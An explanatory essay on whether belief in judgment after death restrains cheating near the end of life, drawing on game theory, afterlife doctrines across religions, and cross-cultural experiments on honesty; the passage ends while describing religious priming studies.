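# Belief in judgment after death as a restraint on conduct at the end of life

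## What is a final period, and how could judgment after death remove it?

Many religions teach that a god, or an impersonal law such as karma, judges how people have lived and rewards or punishes them after they die. Christian, Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist traditions all contain versions of this idea. Economists, anthropologists and psychologists have mostly asked whether people who believe it behave differently. They might, because the belief could keep them honest when their other reasons for honesty are running out. Plato raised this idea in the *Phaedo*, where he remarks that death would be a boon for the wicked if it released them from everything. Johnson and Krüger (2004) open *The Good of Wrath*, their evolutionary account of divine punishment, with this line.

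People are often honest partly because they expect to deal with each other again. A shopkeeper gives fair weight partly because she wants the customer to come back, and a man repays his brother partly because he may need to borrow again. These motives weaken as less time remains. The final period of a relationship or a life is its last stretch, after which no reward or punishment can ordinarily follow. Someone who cheats then, and cares only about the consequences to himself, seems to get away with it.

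### Why the last round spoils the earlier ones

Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So two players who care only about their own payoffs both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

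When the game is repeated, each player can answer a defection today with a defection tomorrow, but this threat fails if both know which round is the last. Suppose they know that they will play exactly a hundred rounds. In round 100 there is no later round in which to retaliate, so both defect. In round 99 both can see that the other will defect in round 100 whatever happens now, so cooperating gains neither player anything, and they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to the start. This is called backward induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives a strict form of its conclusion, that permanent defection by both is the only pair of strategies in which each player replies as well as possible to the other at every point the game could reach.

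David Hume described the bare last move two centuries before anyone drew a payoff table. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer who has had his help today has no selfish reason to return it, his neighbour foresees this, and both lose their harvests. (It is easy to imagine Hume's first farmer as a man who does not expect to live until his neighbour's harvest.)

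Cooperation between real players rarely unravels all the way back to the first round. They treat a long game of known length much like one with no announced end, except in the last few rounds. Theorists have therefore relaxed the proof's assumptions, which require each player to be certain that the other is rational, and certain of the other's certainty, however many rounds of cooperation have gone before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that some doubt about the other player's rationality can be enough to sustain cooperation. If a player thinks the other might be following tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move), there are equilibria in which both defect only near the end. This helps explain cooperation during long relationships but not restraint at a deathbed, since the players still defect in the last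 rounds.

### Uncertain deaths and expected ones

Most people do not know which of their dealings with somebody will be the last, which makes the final-period problem much less severe. Suppose a player dies after each round with some fixed probability, and both players follow a trigger strategy, in which each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Richardson and McBride (2009), in *Religion, longevity, and cooperation*, show that this sustains cooperation if the death rate per round is no higher than the loss from a collapse of cooperation divided by the gap between the payoffs from successful cheating and from collapse. With the payoffs above, that is (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), or one half. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Dynamic Games*, give a version of the condition in terms of expected remaining rounds. With the same payoffs, cooperation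 holds as long as each player expects at least one more round. If a round is a week's trading, people in ordinary old age can expect well over one.

Gregory Kavka objected in 1983 that everyone can compute an upper bound on the number of sales, since everyone knows that no shopkeeper will live a thousand years or make more than one sale a second, and that backward induction seems to need nothing more. The usual answer is that knowing an upper bound differs from knowing where the end falls. For the unravelling to start, both parties must be able to name a round at which defection begins to pay, and each must know that the other has named it. Becker and Cudd pointed out that this does not require a definite last round. It is enough that the chance of continuing drops too low at some stage and stays too low. But a healthy shopkeeper and her customer can hardly compute when that stage will come,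 let alone agree on it.

A terminal diagnosis raises the chance that any given dealing is the last, perhaps past the threshold, and puts a rough date on the end. Its effect on cooperation depends on who knows about it. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) analyses partners who each know privately when they will leave. Its examples are departing colleagues and dissolving law firms, but the model also fits a patient who keeps her prognosis to herself. A partner always shirks in her last period, but she may cooperate until then, because her colleague expects the partnership to continue and her good conduct keeps him working through the period in which she will exploit him. If the exit dates are public, cooperation collapses from the beginning. The main result is that long cooperation is still possible as long as the two private dates are not perfectly correlated, although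 the strategies that sustain it involve carefully tuned randomising, which is hard to imagine people doing at a bedside. On this analysis, a patient who keeps her diagnosis secret betrays others only once, at the end, but disclosing it removes the selfish grounds for trust much sooner.

This argument shows only that ordinary self-interest stops restraining people who are dying. Whether they actually cheat is an empirical question, and the evidence on crime after diagnosis comes later.

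### Carrying on, or settling up

Belief in an afterlife could remove the final period if people expect their relationships to continue after death. They may believe that the dead still need the living, or that they will meet the same people again. Without a last round, backward induction has no starting point. This makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium. The threat of retaliation also depends on someone being able and willing to punish a person who has died.

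A terminal sanction is a reward or penalty that someone delivers after the last round, according to what the person did. It doesn't require the parties to meet again, because it changes the payoff from the act itself. It can therefore restrain a man from cheating a stranger on the last day of his life, even if the stranger would never find out.

English craft guilds after the Black Death combined the two. Their members believed in purgatory, a period of torment after death that the prayers of the living could ease, and the guilds prayed for deceased members and threatened to leave out rule-breakers. Richardson and McBride argue that this threat could maintain standards of workmanship when plague had made lives too short for commercial retaliation to work. In their model, the value a craftsman must place on the prayers *falls* as mortality rises. With the payoffs above and no membership fees,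 the prayers must be worth 18 to outweigh a lifetime of shoddy work at a death rate of one in ten per round, but only about 1.3 at six in ten. A shorter life leaves less time to enjoy the proceeds of cheating, while the penalty after death stays the same size. The most interesting property of sanctions after death here is that they grow stronger relative to temptation as earthly sanctions weaken.

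The guilds' version depended on survivors to pray for the dead, while a god's would not. In Richardson and McBride's model, if nearly everyone dies, nobody is left to pray and cooperation of every kind fails. They suggest this may have happened in the plague's first years. The history fits their account but does not prove it. Guilds that combined trade and prayer multiplied after 1350 and vanished within a generation of 1547, but the Crown prohibited guilds from praying for the dead that year, which would have ended them regardless of their members' incentives.

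People can behave well at the end without believing in an afterlife, and any test of the effect of religious belief must account for this. Milchtaich and Weiss suppose that each round of successful cooperation makes the players care a little more about each other. With the payoffs used here, a player stops wanting to defect once four fifths of his concern has moved from his own payoff to the average of both players' payoffs. If each round reduces his remaining selfishness by a tenth, that takes sixteen rounds. An old couple or long-standing business partners might therefore behave impeccably to the last without thinking about hell.

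### When the expected penalty is large enough

The economics of crime has a standard way to write down what a threatened penalty does. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, takes the deterrent, as a first approximation, to be the probability of punishment times its size, so that a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters like a certain $100. Judgment after death calls for one more term, because most traditions offer some form of remission: a way to cancel the penalty through repentance, restitution, ritual or grace. A self-interested person then holds back from a wrong when

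$$p(1-r)L > g$$

where *p* is her credence that judgment will take place, *r* the chance of remission that she expects if it does, *L* the penalty for this wrong and *g* what she gains by committing it. *L* and *g* have to be in the same units, and the formula assumes that she weighs gambles by their average outcome.

In the last round of the dilemma, *g* depends on what the other player does. Defecting gains 2 against a cooperator (5 instead of 3) and 1 against a defector (1 instead of 0). Suppose the penalty is 100 and the player thinks judgment is quite unlikely, with *p* = 0.03. Her expected penalty is 3 if she expects no remission and 1.5 if she thinks remission is as likely as not. The table shows her payoffs with the expected penalty subtracted whenever she defects.

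| Expected penalty | She defects, other cooperates | Both cooperate | Both defect | She cooperates, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no belief) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 (*r* = 0.5) | 3.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 (*r* = 0) | 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

With an expected penalty of 3 for defecting, she does best to cooperate whatever the other player does. She gets 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −2 if the other player defects. This removes the dilemma from the last round and from every earlier round to which the same penalty applies. In this example she thinks the penalty is only three per cent likely, but it is fifty times as large as the most she could gain by defecting.

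At 1.5, defecting still gives a higher payoff than cooperating against a cooperator (3.5 versus 3), but no longer against a defector (−0.5 versus 0). If both players hold this belief, they are playing the game known as chicken, in which each would like to be the only one to defect and neither wants both to do it. There are two stable outcomes in which one player exploits and the other gives way, and a third in which each defects half the time. A hope of pardon at even odds therefore turns a game in which both players cooperate into one in which at least one of them probably defects. The change happens when *r* reaches one third, and above two thirds the original dilemma returns.

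Even the middling belief can support cooperation before the last rounds. Milchtaich and Weiss summarise a theorem by Benoit and Krishna that long games of known length can support cooperation if a single round has two equilibria and each player prefers one to the other. Chicken has two such equilibria, so two players can cooperate for most of the game under the threat that whoever cheats first will have to give way in the last rounds. Players in the ordinary dilemma can't use this threat because a single round has only one equilibrium.

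Fear of judgment restrains the person who has it but does not protect them from people who lack it. A believer who meets an unbeliever in the last round cooperates and gets 0, while the unbeliever gets 5. A society therefore gets the mutual benefit only if the fear is common enough.

### Infinite penalties and people with nothing left to lose

A doctrine of eternal torment would satisfy the condition by making *L* infinite, but this does not match how believers behave. If the penalty is infinite, the left-hand side is infinite for any credence above zero and any chance of remission short of certainty. Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal's argument that one should bet on God because the possible reward has no limit, has the same structure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* explains that any finite probability of an infinite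 gain gives an infinite expectation, which outweighs the finite entries in the table. Applied to cheating, this reasoning implies that a person who gives hell one chance in a million should never shave a coin. People with far firmer beliefs have shaved many coins, so either they do not treat the penalty as infinite or they do not multiply it by its probability when deciding what to do.

If the penalty is infinite, acts also can't be ranked by their expected value. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* credits Jeffrey, Duff and Hajek with the point that someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God has the same infinite expectation as someone who simply wagers. Likewise, one petty fraud that carries any risk of hell has the same expected penalty as a lifetime of murder, and a sincere plan to repent that might fail is no better than no plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's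 *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* records one way to avoid this, which is to give God's existence an infinitesimal probability, on the ground that infinitely many possible gods deserve even-handed treatment. The expected penalty then need not be infinite. But nobody could report such a probability in a survey, and it does not look much like what religious people believe. For explaining behaviour, it seems better to keep *L* finite and read it as the weight the penalty carries with someone at the moment of choosing.

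A different problem arises with people who already expect the worst. In Stigler's example, the law executes a man for a minor assault and also for murder, so once he has committed the assault, he faces no further penalty for killing. Likewise, a thief who will lose his hand for taking five dollars may as well take five thousand. Marginal deterrence, the extra penalty that one more wrong adds, is what restrains an offender at any given moment. For a person certain of damnation, that extra penalty is zero, because his *L*, however terrible, no longer depends on what he does next.

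Remission can therefore either weaken or strengthen restraint, which the simple formula does not show. For a person with a clean record, the prospect of pardon lowers the expected penalty for a wrong. For a person who already has a great deal to answer for, it may be the only reason another wrong would raise his expected penalty, provided that the wrong would reduce his chance of pardon. With the numbers above, a sinner who puts that chance at one half and thinks that another crime would forfeit it stands to lose 0.03 × 0.5 × 100, or 1.5, by committing it. Without hope of pardon, he stands to lose nothing. The same is true of someone certain of pardon whatever he does, since his expected penalty is zero before and after the crime. The incentive depends on leaving people uncertain whether they will be pardoned, and religions differ a good deal in whether their teaching about forgiveness does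 that for the dying.

### Gods who punish, and when they do it

Two hypotheses about the effects of such beliefs recur in the research. In Johnson and Krüger's early version of the supernatural punishment hypothesis, groups cooperate better when someone punishes cheats, but punishing takes effort and is risky, so everybody would rather leave it to others. If people believe that gods, spirits or impersonal forces will punish cheats, the threat deters cheating without anyone having to carry it out, which may partly explain why such beliefs spread. The big gods hypothesis holds that belief in powerful, watchful gods who care about morality helped large societies of strangers to cooperate. The preprint *Fear of supernatural punishment harmonises human societies with nature* calls this the moralising gods hypothesis and describes it as one about gods who monitor people and enforce moral conduct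 in complex societies.

Neither hypothesis is specifically about the end of life. Johnson and Krüger write of a threat "in the present and/or in the afterlife", and for their purposes they can treat the two together, since a young forager who fears illness and one who fears hell may both share the meat. The difference matters in the final period. A god who punishes fraud with disease or a failed harvest has plenty of time to act against a thirty-year-old cheat, but very little against one who expects to die within two weeks. Belief that a god is watching now may still produce shame, and belief that misfortune will fall on one's children extends the future in the way that a continuing relationship does. But if a dying person fears only penalties that must reach the offender during life, *L* has shrunk to whatever can still happen in the time remaining.

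## Which afterlife doctrines make conduct at the end of life count?

For judgment after death to restrain a dying person, someone or something must know what he did (a watcher), and that knowledge must last until the judgment (a record). A judge or an impersonal law must attach a consequence to the deed, and the consequence must be bad enough to matter (a sanction). The person must also survive death in some form to receive it. Rules of remission determine what he can do to escape it. Traditions differ on these points.

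| Doctrine | Watcher and record | Judge | Sanction | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian weighing of the heart | The dead person's own heart remembers and can testify | Osiris, with 42 other judges | Annihilation | The dead person |
| Plato's myth of Er | The judges know, and fasten a sign of the verdict to each soul | Unnamed judges | Tenfold repayment over a thousand years | The soul, before its next life |
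| Christian judgment | God knows everything | God | Hell, and for Catholics also purgatory | The soul, later reunited with its body |
| Qur'anic day of judgment | Angels write down each person's deeds | God | The Fire | The resurrected person |
| Buddhist karma | None needed | None needed | A bad rebirth | A later being continuous with the dead one |
| Calvinist predestination | God knows everything | God, who chose before creation whom to save | Hell | The soul, later reunited with its body |

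### Sanctions that grow with each wrong, and sanctions that don't

The Egyptian judgment of the dead is among the oldest on record. *Judgment after Death (Negative Confession)* (Stadler 2008) describes the typical picture, in which a god leads the dead person into a hall where a scale weighs the heart against a feather, the symbol of *maat* (truth, justice and cosmic order). The god Thoth writes down the result. A beast that is part lion, part crocodile and part hippopotamus stands ready to eat a sinner's heart, which ends the sinner's existence. In the accompanying text, the dead person names each of the 42 judges and denies a different sin to each. Egyptians copied this list for more than 1,500 years with few changes. The threat of judgment may be older, since some tombs of the Fourth Dynasty, in the third millennium BC, carry warnings to visitors that anyone who violates the tomb's purity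 will face judgment before the Great God.

The standard was impossibly high. The dead had to deny sins that included telling lies, losing their temper and making anyone weep, and Griffin (2019), in *(Dis)Order in the Court*, argues that the heart had to balance exactly. Taken literally, this leaves no marginal deterrence, because a man who once made his sister cry already faces annihilation and would face no greater punishment for robbing her as well.

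Egyptians dealt with the problem through magic. One spell was meant to stop the heart from testifying against its owner, and embalmers placed a scarab amulet carved with it over the mummy's heart. For a believer who trusted the amulet completely, *r*, the chance of remission, was close to one whatever he did. Griffin denies that people meant to cheat the court, and thinks they used magic to make up for the ordinary failings of a decent life. That seems plausible, but the incentive depends on whether they thought the amulet would also silence a murderer's heart, and her evidence doesn't settle that.

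Plato's *Republic* ends with a scheme that works much better as a deterrent. Er, a soldier killed in battle, revives on his funeral pyre and reports that judges send the unjust below the earth, where they are punished ten times over for each wrong. Every further wrong therefore adds to the punishment. If a thief's penalty is ten times what he gained and he expects no pardon, the threat restrains him as long as he thinks the story has more than one chance in ten of being true. The exception is a class of incurable tyrants, who are never released and so have nothing further to lose. In the *Phaedo*, Plato allows a kind of remission in which people who killed in anger and regretted it may leave their torment when their victims agree.

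The weak point in doctrines of rebirth is whether the person who did wrong is the one who is punished. Plato's souls are punished before they drink from the river of forgetfulness and begin new lives, so they can still remember their crimes. Buddhist teaching holds that no permanent self carries over, and traditionally compares rebirth to a flame passing from one lamp to another. Someone who cares only about himself may wonder why he should give up anything for the person born next. The more he feels this way, the smaller *L*, the weight he gives the penalty, becomes.

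### Gods who punish the living or their children

Many gods punish wrongdoing without judging the dead. Purzycki (2025), in *Morality and the Gods*, argues that a link between religion and morality is common around the world, though its forms vary widely. Only some of those forms bear on a person with two weeks to live. Babylonians hoped for help from their god Marduk and feared his anger, and *“Big Gods” in Ancient Mesopotamia* stresses that they imagined him as benevolent as well as punitive. But they mostly expected his anger to bring illness or misfortune during life. In Mesopotamian literature, the dead generally share a gloomy underworld, where their comfort depends more on offerings from surviving relatives than on how honestly they lived. Someone near death therefore had less reason to fear punishment than someone with years left to live.

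Punishing descendants is one way to deter a person who may die before he can be punished himself. Herodotus tells of a Spartan, Glaucus, who had agreed to look after a stranger's money and asked the oracle at Delphi whether he could keep it by swearing a false oath. The oracle told him to swear, since death comes to honest men too, but added that Oath has a nameless child, without hands or feet, who hunts down a perjurer's whole family. Glaucus returned the money, but his line still died out, because the oracle held that asking was as bad as doing it. The oracle concedes that the false oath would benefit Glaucus in his own lifetime, but the penalty also falls on his family, so his death can't cancel it.

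The Hebrew Bible has a similar threat in Exodus, where God punishes children for their fathers' sins to the third and fourth generation, although Ezekiel later insists that each person answers only for his own. In the restraint condition, *L* becomes the harm to the children multiplied by how much the offender cares about them. A devoted grandmother therefore has much to fear from this threat on her last day, while a man who is childless or has quarrelled with his heirs has nothing to fear from it.

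### Repentance when death is near

Even a doctrine that otherwise meets the conditions for restraining the dying can still fail to do so if it lets them gain forgiveness at the last minute. In the Gospels, labourers hired for the last hour get a full day's wage, and Jesus promises paradise to a thief being crucified beside him. The main Christian churches have accordingly accepted sincere repentance on a deathbed.

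Here *r* is the chance that the sinner gets an opportunity to repent, multiplied by the chance that his repentance is then good enough. In the earlier example, the expected penalty without remission is 3, and cheating gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a cheat. Suppose that a healthy man puts his chance of dying slowly, in his right mind and with a priest in reach, at 0.4, and the chance that his repentance would then succeed at 0.8. His *r* is 0.32 and his expected penalty is 2.04, just enough to keep him honest. When he falls ill and learns that he is dying, the chance of an opportunity rises to 0.9, *r* rises to 0.72, and the expected penalty drops to 0.84, too little to stop him cheating anyone. In this example, the diagnosis therefore removes the fear of hell as a restraint, along with the fear of losing customers. An execution removes still more of the uncertainty about opportunity,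 which is why a few people have committed murder in order to die repentant.

Churches have rules that make deathbed repentance harder to exploit. Catholic theology requires the penitent to resolve not to sin again, and treats sinning in the expectation of pardon as a further sin, presumption. Confessors could also insist on restitution, as they did with dying usurers. Planned repentance is also psychologically difficult, because a man who commits fraud intending to regret it later will have trouble regretting it when his plan has worked.

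Purgatory changes the sum in a different way. In Catholic teaching, forgiveness saves the sinner from hell but may leave him a temporary punishment to undergo. If *T* is the weight of that punishment, the condition for restraint becomes

$$p\,[(1-r)L + rT] > g$$

so that even certain forgiveness leaves an expected penalty of *pT*. In the example, where *L* is 100, a purgatory with a weight of about 54 would make the dying man honest again whatever he expects of others. Protestants who abolished purgatory and kept deathbed forgiveness set *T* to zero. But medieval Catholics had ways of reducing it as well, including indulgences, which Blomberg, DeLeire and Hess (2006), in *The (After) Life-Cycle Theory of Religious Contributions*, describe as a way to purchase forgiveness or a shorter stay in purgatory. They date the end of grants involving fees to 1567, under Pope Pius V.

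According to Qur'an 4:18, God does not accept repentance from people who keep sinning until they are dying and only then say they repent. The standard example is Pharaoh, who declared his faith as he drowned. The Mufti of Federal Territory's Office in Malaysia explains that God rejected this declaration because Pharaoh was at his last breath and could do nothing else.

How much this affects *r* depends on when the deadline falls, and most commentators put it very late. Ibn Kathir's fourteenth-century *Tafsir* (a commentary on the Qur'an) cites a saying of Muhammad that God accepts repentance until the soul reaches the throat. Early authorities he quotes place the limit just before the person sees the angel of death, or just before the last breath, and one holds that any time before death counts as "soon" enough. A patient with two weeks to live can therefore cheat his business partner today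 and still have most of two weeks to repent. Repentance comes too late only in the last minutes, when he is too ill to cheat anyone. The deadline does add a risk for people who put off repenting, because they may lose consciousness first.

The Shi'i commentary *Al-mizan an Exegesis of the Qur'an (volume Eight)* explains the deadline for repentance by arguing that repentance means choosing to return to God's service, and that no choice is left once the signs of death appear. It treats remorse at that point as a way to escape punishment, and argues that the sinner would go back to his old ways if the danger passed. Amina Inloes, a scholar of Shi'i hadith, applies this to people who do wrong intentionally and count on repenting at the last minute, arguing that they will not have that option.

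This rule creates good incentives, whether or not anyone designed it to. It sets *r* to zero for exactly the people whom the prospect of pardon would tempt, and leaves it high for those who sinned in anger or ignorance and now need a reason to stop. But the rule has gaps. A believer can doubt whether he really planned his sin, and *Al-mizan* allows that intercession may still save a believer who dies in sin, if he was not arrogant or negligent about repenting.

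### The last thought

Some Buddhist traditions give the moment of death more weight than either Christianity or Islam does. In an early discourse, *The Greater Analysis of Action*, the Buddha describes a man who kills, steals and lies but is reborn in a heavenly world. The introduction to Ñanamoli Thera's translation, the *Maha Kammavibhanga Sutta*, sets out all four combinations of conduct and rebirth, including the good man who goes to hell. The Buddha explains that other deeds, earlier or later, may take effect first, as may the view the person holds while dying. Right view at death can therefore delay the results of the killer's bad deeds, but he will still experience them in this life, the next or a later one.

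Pure Land Buddhists in medieval Japan hoped for rebirth in the realm of the Buddha Amida, where liberation was assured. The monk Genshin (942–1017) popularised a scripture promising this rebirth to even the worst sinner who managed ten consecutive thoughts of Amida at death. In *Right Thoughts at the Last Moment*, the historian Jacqueline Stone traces how such beliefs led people to try to control the way they died. *Deathbed Rituals and Jodo Shinshu* (Higashi Honganji USA, 2023) quotes Stone on the belief that a single distracted thought at death could undo a lifetime of devotion, which made people dread dying delirious, unconscious or in great pain.

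The simple restraint condition fails here because it assumes that someone who avoids the wrong is safe. The deterrent is the amount by which the wrong raises the chance of a bad outcome, multiplied by *pL*. Suppose an honest person thinks she has a 20 per cent chance of dying badly distracted, and that committing a fraud would raise it to 25 per cent. With *pL* at 3, the fraud adds only 0.15 to her expected loss. She is terrified, but little of her terror gives her a reason to be honest, and she might worry more about morphine clouding her mind than about committing fraud.

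People again have a reason to restrain themselves if they think their conduct shapes their last thought. The fifth-century commentator Buddhaghosa names habitual deeds, and deeds vividly remembered at death, among those most likely to determine the next birth. A wrong done in the last week of life is hard to put out of mind, so on this view it counts for more than the same wrong done at thirty. If she thinks a theft in that week would raise her chance of a bad death from 20 to 90 per cent, its expected loss is 2.1, which is enough to stop her.

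In *Concerning Thought and No-thought*, the thirteenth-century teacher Shinran rejected anxiety about the moment of death. He held that this moment matters to people who rely on their own practices, but that a person of true *shinjin* (entrusting faith) is already in Amida's grasp and has nothing to wait for. This view removes the dangers of the deathbed, and with them an incentive to behave well. Shinran evidently saw that followers might take it as permission to do wrong, since he warned them against taking poison just because they had the antidote.

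### When the verdict is already fixed

Calvinist predestination removes the incentive even more thoroughly. If God decided before creation whom to save, without regard to anything they would do, then committing fraud on the last day of life does not change *L*, however large *L* may be.

Calvinists had no reputation for deathbed fraud, though. Max Weber's explanation was that believers looked to their own disciplined conduct for signs that God had chosen them. A wrong would then be evidence of damnation without being its cause. Conduct at the end of life could be especially strong evidence, because Calvinists also teach that the truly chosen persevere to the end. Decision theorists have long disputed whether it makes sense to avoid an act only because it would be evidence of something bad. But the motive seems psychologically realistic, since a man who has believed himself saved for forty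 years would presumably hate to find out otherwise by forging a will.

### Putting religion off until old age

If late repentance counts in full, a calculating person might put off religion until late in life. Some fourth-century Christians delayed baptism because they believed it washed away all earlier sins and could happen only once. The emperor Constantine was baptised shortly before he died in 337. Augustine, whose mother put off his baptism, recalled people saying that someone unbaptised should be left to do as he liked.

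Papyrakis and Selvaretnam (2009), in *The Greying Church*, turn this into a model. A person has a youth, possibly an old age, and then an afterlife. Being religious costs income and brings some benefits now, such as company and comfort. It also improves the chance of heaven, most for people who are religious throughout, less for those who start late, and least for those who start and give up, who do worse than people who never began. A young person who would take up religion in old age anyway puts it off if

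$$B + V\,[\lambda\delta(1-a) + (1-\lambda)(1-e)] < c$$

Here *c* is the income she would lose by being religious in youth, and *B* is the present benefits of religion. *V* is the value to her now of the full chance of heaven, after allowing for her doubts and for discounting. She reaches old age with probability *λ* and discounts it by *δ*. A late starter keeps a fraction *a* of the full chance, and someone who never starts keeps *e*. The bracket contains the two gains from starting early, which are a better chance of heaven if she lives to be old and protection if she dies before she would otherwise have started.

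Suppose *B* is 0, *c* is 2, *V* is 10, *δ* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.2, and she has a 90 per cent chance of reaching old age. If late observance counts in full (*a* = 1), starting early is worth only 0.8 to her, so she waits. If late starters keep only half the chance of heaven, starting early is worth 4.4, so she starts at once. She also starts at once if late observance counts in full but she has only a 50 per cent chance of reaching old age, because protection against dying before she starts is then worth 4.

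The model assumes that people know all these quantities, can change course only once, at the start of old age, and earn less when old, so religious activity costs them less income then. It describes churchgoing and prayer and doesn't address honesty specifically. Papyrakis and Selvaretnam treat Catholicism and Buddhism as traditions where a lifetime's effort matters, and most Protestant churches as ones where *a* is close to 1. The deathbed doctrines complicate this classification, because a Catholic who repents at eighty can escape hell as completely as a lifelong communicant, and the main penalty for the delay is purgatory. Strict predestination doesn't fit either, because it would put both *a* and *e* at 1, leaving no otherworldly reason to be religious at any age.

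The evidence for the model comes from about 60 countries. Where life expectancy is ten years higher, the share of people who describe themselves as religious is about 8 percentage points lower, and monthly attendance is about 16 points lower. The difference in attendance falls to 8 to 10 points after allowing for belief in heaven, hell or God. These figures are equally consistent with the model and with general secularisation. They don't separate the young from the old, so they can't show whether people are putting religion off or have dropped it.

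Research on age and religious activity began with Azzi and Ehrenberg's *Household Allocation of Time and Church Attendance* (1975), which modelled attendance as rising with age, partly as an investment in the afterlife. Later researchers disputed whether age mattered after controlling for other characteristics. Using American spending surveys from 1982 to 1998, Blomberg and colleagues found that religious gifts rose from just under 3 per cent of a household's other spending at age 30 to over 10 per cent among people in their mid-eighties. Their model predicts that gifts should rise relative to other spending as death becomes more likely if they also bring a benefit after death, but not if they bring only present satisfaction. A simulation with a strong afterlife motive follows the actual rise reasonably well, while one with almost no such motive is much flatter.

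The rise could have other causes, such as older people having fewer other expenses or belonging to a more devout generation. *Church attendance, age, and belief in the afterlife*, which used data from 1973 and 1980, found that people's own ratings of how religious they were mattered more for attendance than whether they believed in an afterlife. A person who gives a tenth of her income to the church can still cheat her sister over their mother's estate, so the effect of belief on honesty needs separate evidence.

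## Do people who believe in divine punishment behave better?

To test whether fear of a god keeps people honest, researchers need to let people cheat without anyone else knowing. Otherwise, believers who behave well may only be afraid of what other people would do. Researchers also need to measure what people believe or remind them of the belief. None of the studies below selected people who were close to death, so the findings apply to the dying only if the belief affects them as it does everyone else.

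### Coins, dice and distant strangers

*Cross-cultural dataset for the evolution of religion and morality project* (Purzycki, Apicella and colleagues, 2016) describes a game that measures cheating without identifying individual cheats. It was played by 591 people at eight sites, including Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, Hindus in Mauritius, Buddhists in Siberia and Christian villagers in Brazil. Each player sits alone with 30 coins, two cups and a two-coloured die. Before each roll, she silently picks a cup. If the die shows one colour, she should put a coin in that cup, and if it shows the other, she should put it in the other cup. Only she knows which cup she picked, so she can change her choice after seeing the die and nobody can prove that she did.

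In one version, the first cup is the player's own and the second belongs to an anonymous person of her religion who lives far away. In the other version, the first cup belongs to somebody of her religion in her own community, so any cheating favours a neighbour. The stakes across the games came to about a day's wage, and the researchers paid out whatever the cups contained. (The Hadza, who make little use of cash, played for maize.)

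Honest players put an average of 15 coins in each cup. A player who leaves only 10 for the stranger may just have been unlucky, since about one honest player in twenty will leave 10 or fewer. But if a hundred players leave an average of 14, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a hundred honest players would average that low less than once in five thousand tries.

After the games, the researchers asked players about the local god who came closest to being all-knowing, punitive and concerned with morality. Those who said this god knows what people do and punishes them for it had played more fairly towards distant strangers of their own religion. Asking afterwards meant that the interview couldn't remind players of God before they rolled the die.

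*Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (Lang and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to 2,228 people from 15 populations and added the dictator game, in which a player divides coins between two people however she likes. *Gods are watching and so what?* (Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues, 2023) describes the link between belief in a watchful, punishing god and unselfish play as small but robust. The link held for sharing with people of the same religion, but LEVYNA, a research group at Masaryk University that took part, reports that sharing with members of other religions varied from site to site.

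This is probably the best evidence that belief in punishing gods goes with fairer treatment of strangers, but the beliefs were not randomly assigned. People who describe their god as punitive may have had stricter parents, or may live where cheats are quickly found out. Ge and colleagues (2019), also summarised by Bendixen and colleagues, found no clear association between fear of supernatural punishment and charitable donations in another set of games with culturally diverse players.

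The studies are also weaker evidence about the afterlife than they seem. The punishment score appears to combine two questions, one on whether the god ever punishes people for their behaviour and one on whether the god can influence what happens to them after they die. Only the second mentions death, and it doesn't mention punishment. A fisherman who expects God to wreck his boat if he cheats could therefore get the same score as one who expects hell. The published data include the answers to each question, so it should be possible to analyse them separately.

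### Does it matter what angers the god?

Lang and colleagues asked people how much their god cared about punishing theft, lying and murder, and the answers did not consistently predict how fairly they played. If people play fairly because they fear a penalty, the answers should have predicted their play, because someone whose god punishes only missed sacrifices would expect no penalty for cheating a stranger out of a coin.

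Asking people directly whether God dislikes murder may be the wrong approach, because most will agree when a researcher suggests it, whether or not they ever think about it. Bendixen and colleagues therefore used an open question, which had people at the same 15 sites list whatever they thought angered their god. Coders calculated the share of each list that concerned harming or helping other people. The team registered its analysis before carrying it out, which stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that supports their hypothesis. Each game had between 1,028 and 1,077 players.

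The main comparison is between people who listed only moral offences and people who listed none. At four sites in the die game (the Hadza camps, Huatasani in Peru, Mauritius and the Fijian island of Yasawa), people with the moral lists were about 5 percentage points more likely to give any given coin to the distant stranger instead of keeping it, or one and a half coins out of 30. Even at these sites the data are compatible with little or no effect, and elsewhere the estimates were close to zero or slightly negative. Results from the dictator game were similarly weak, and Hadza players who listed only moral offences were, if anything, more likely to give the stranger nothing. The team reached the same conclusion when it counted only offences related to sharing and exchange.

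A deterrence theory predicts that a god's moral concern should matter most when the god also knows about the wrong and punishes it. Bendixen and colleagues tested for this combination but had too few participants to settle the question. Rating the god as punitive generally went with fairer play, and rating the god as knowledgeable did so more clearly.

If people were calculating penalties, one would expect the list of punishable offences to matter more than it did. The pattern looks more like the effect of feeling watched. But the team points out that a stranger's request to roll a two-coloured die may not resemble anything that people in these places think their god cares about. The team also suggests that moral beliefs might only bring people up to the fair split, since the larger effects in the die game appeared mostly where players were otherwise keeping more than their share.

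### Reminding people of God

Religious priming avoids the problem that believers differ from unbelievers in other ways. The experimenter reminds a random half of the subjects of religious ideas, then compares how the two halves behave. In 2007 Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan had half their subjects unscramble sentences containing words such as *spirit* and *divine*, then gave every subject ten one-dollar coins to divide with an anonymous stranger. In their first experiment, with 50 people, those who had seen the religious words gave away $4.22 on average and the others gave $1.84.

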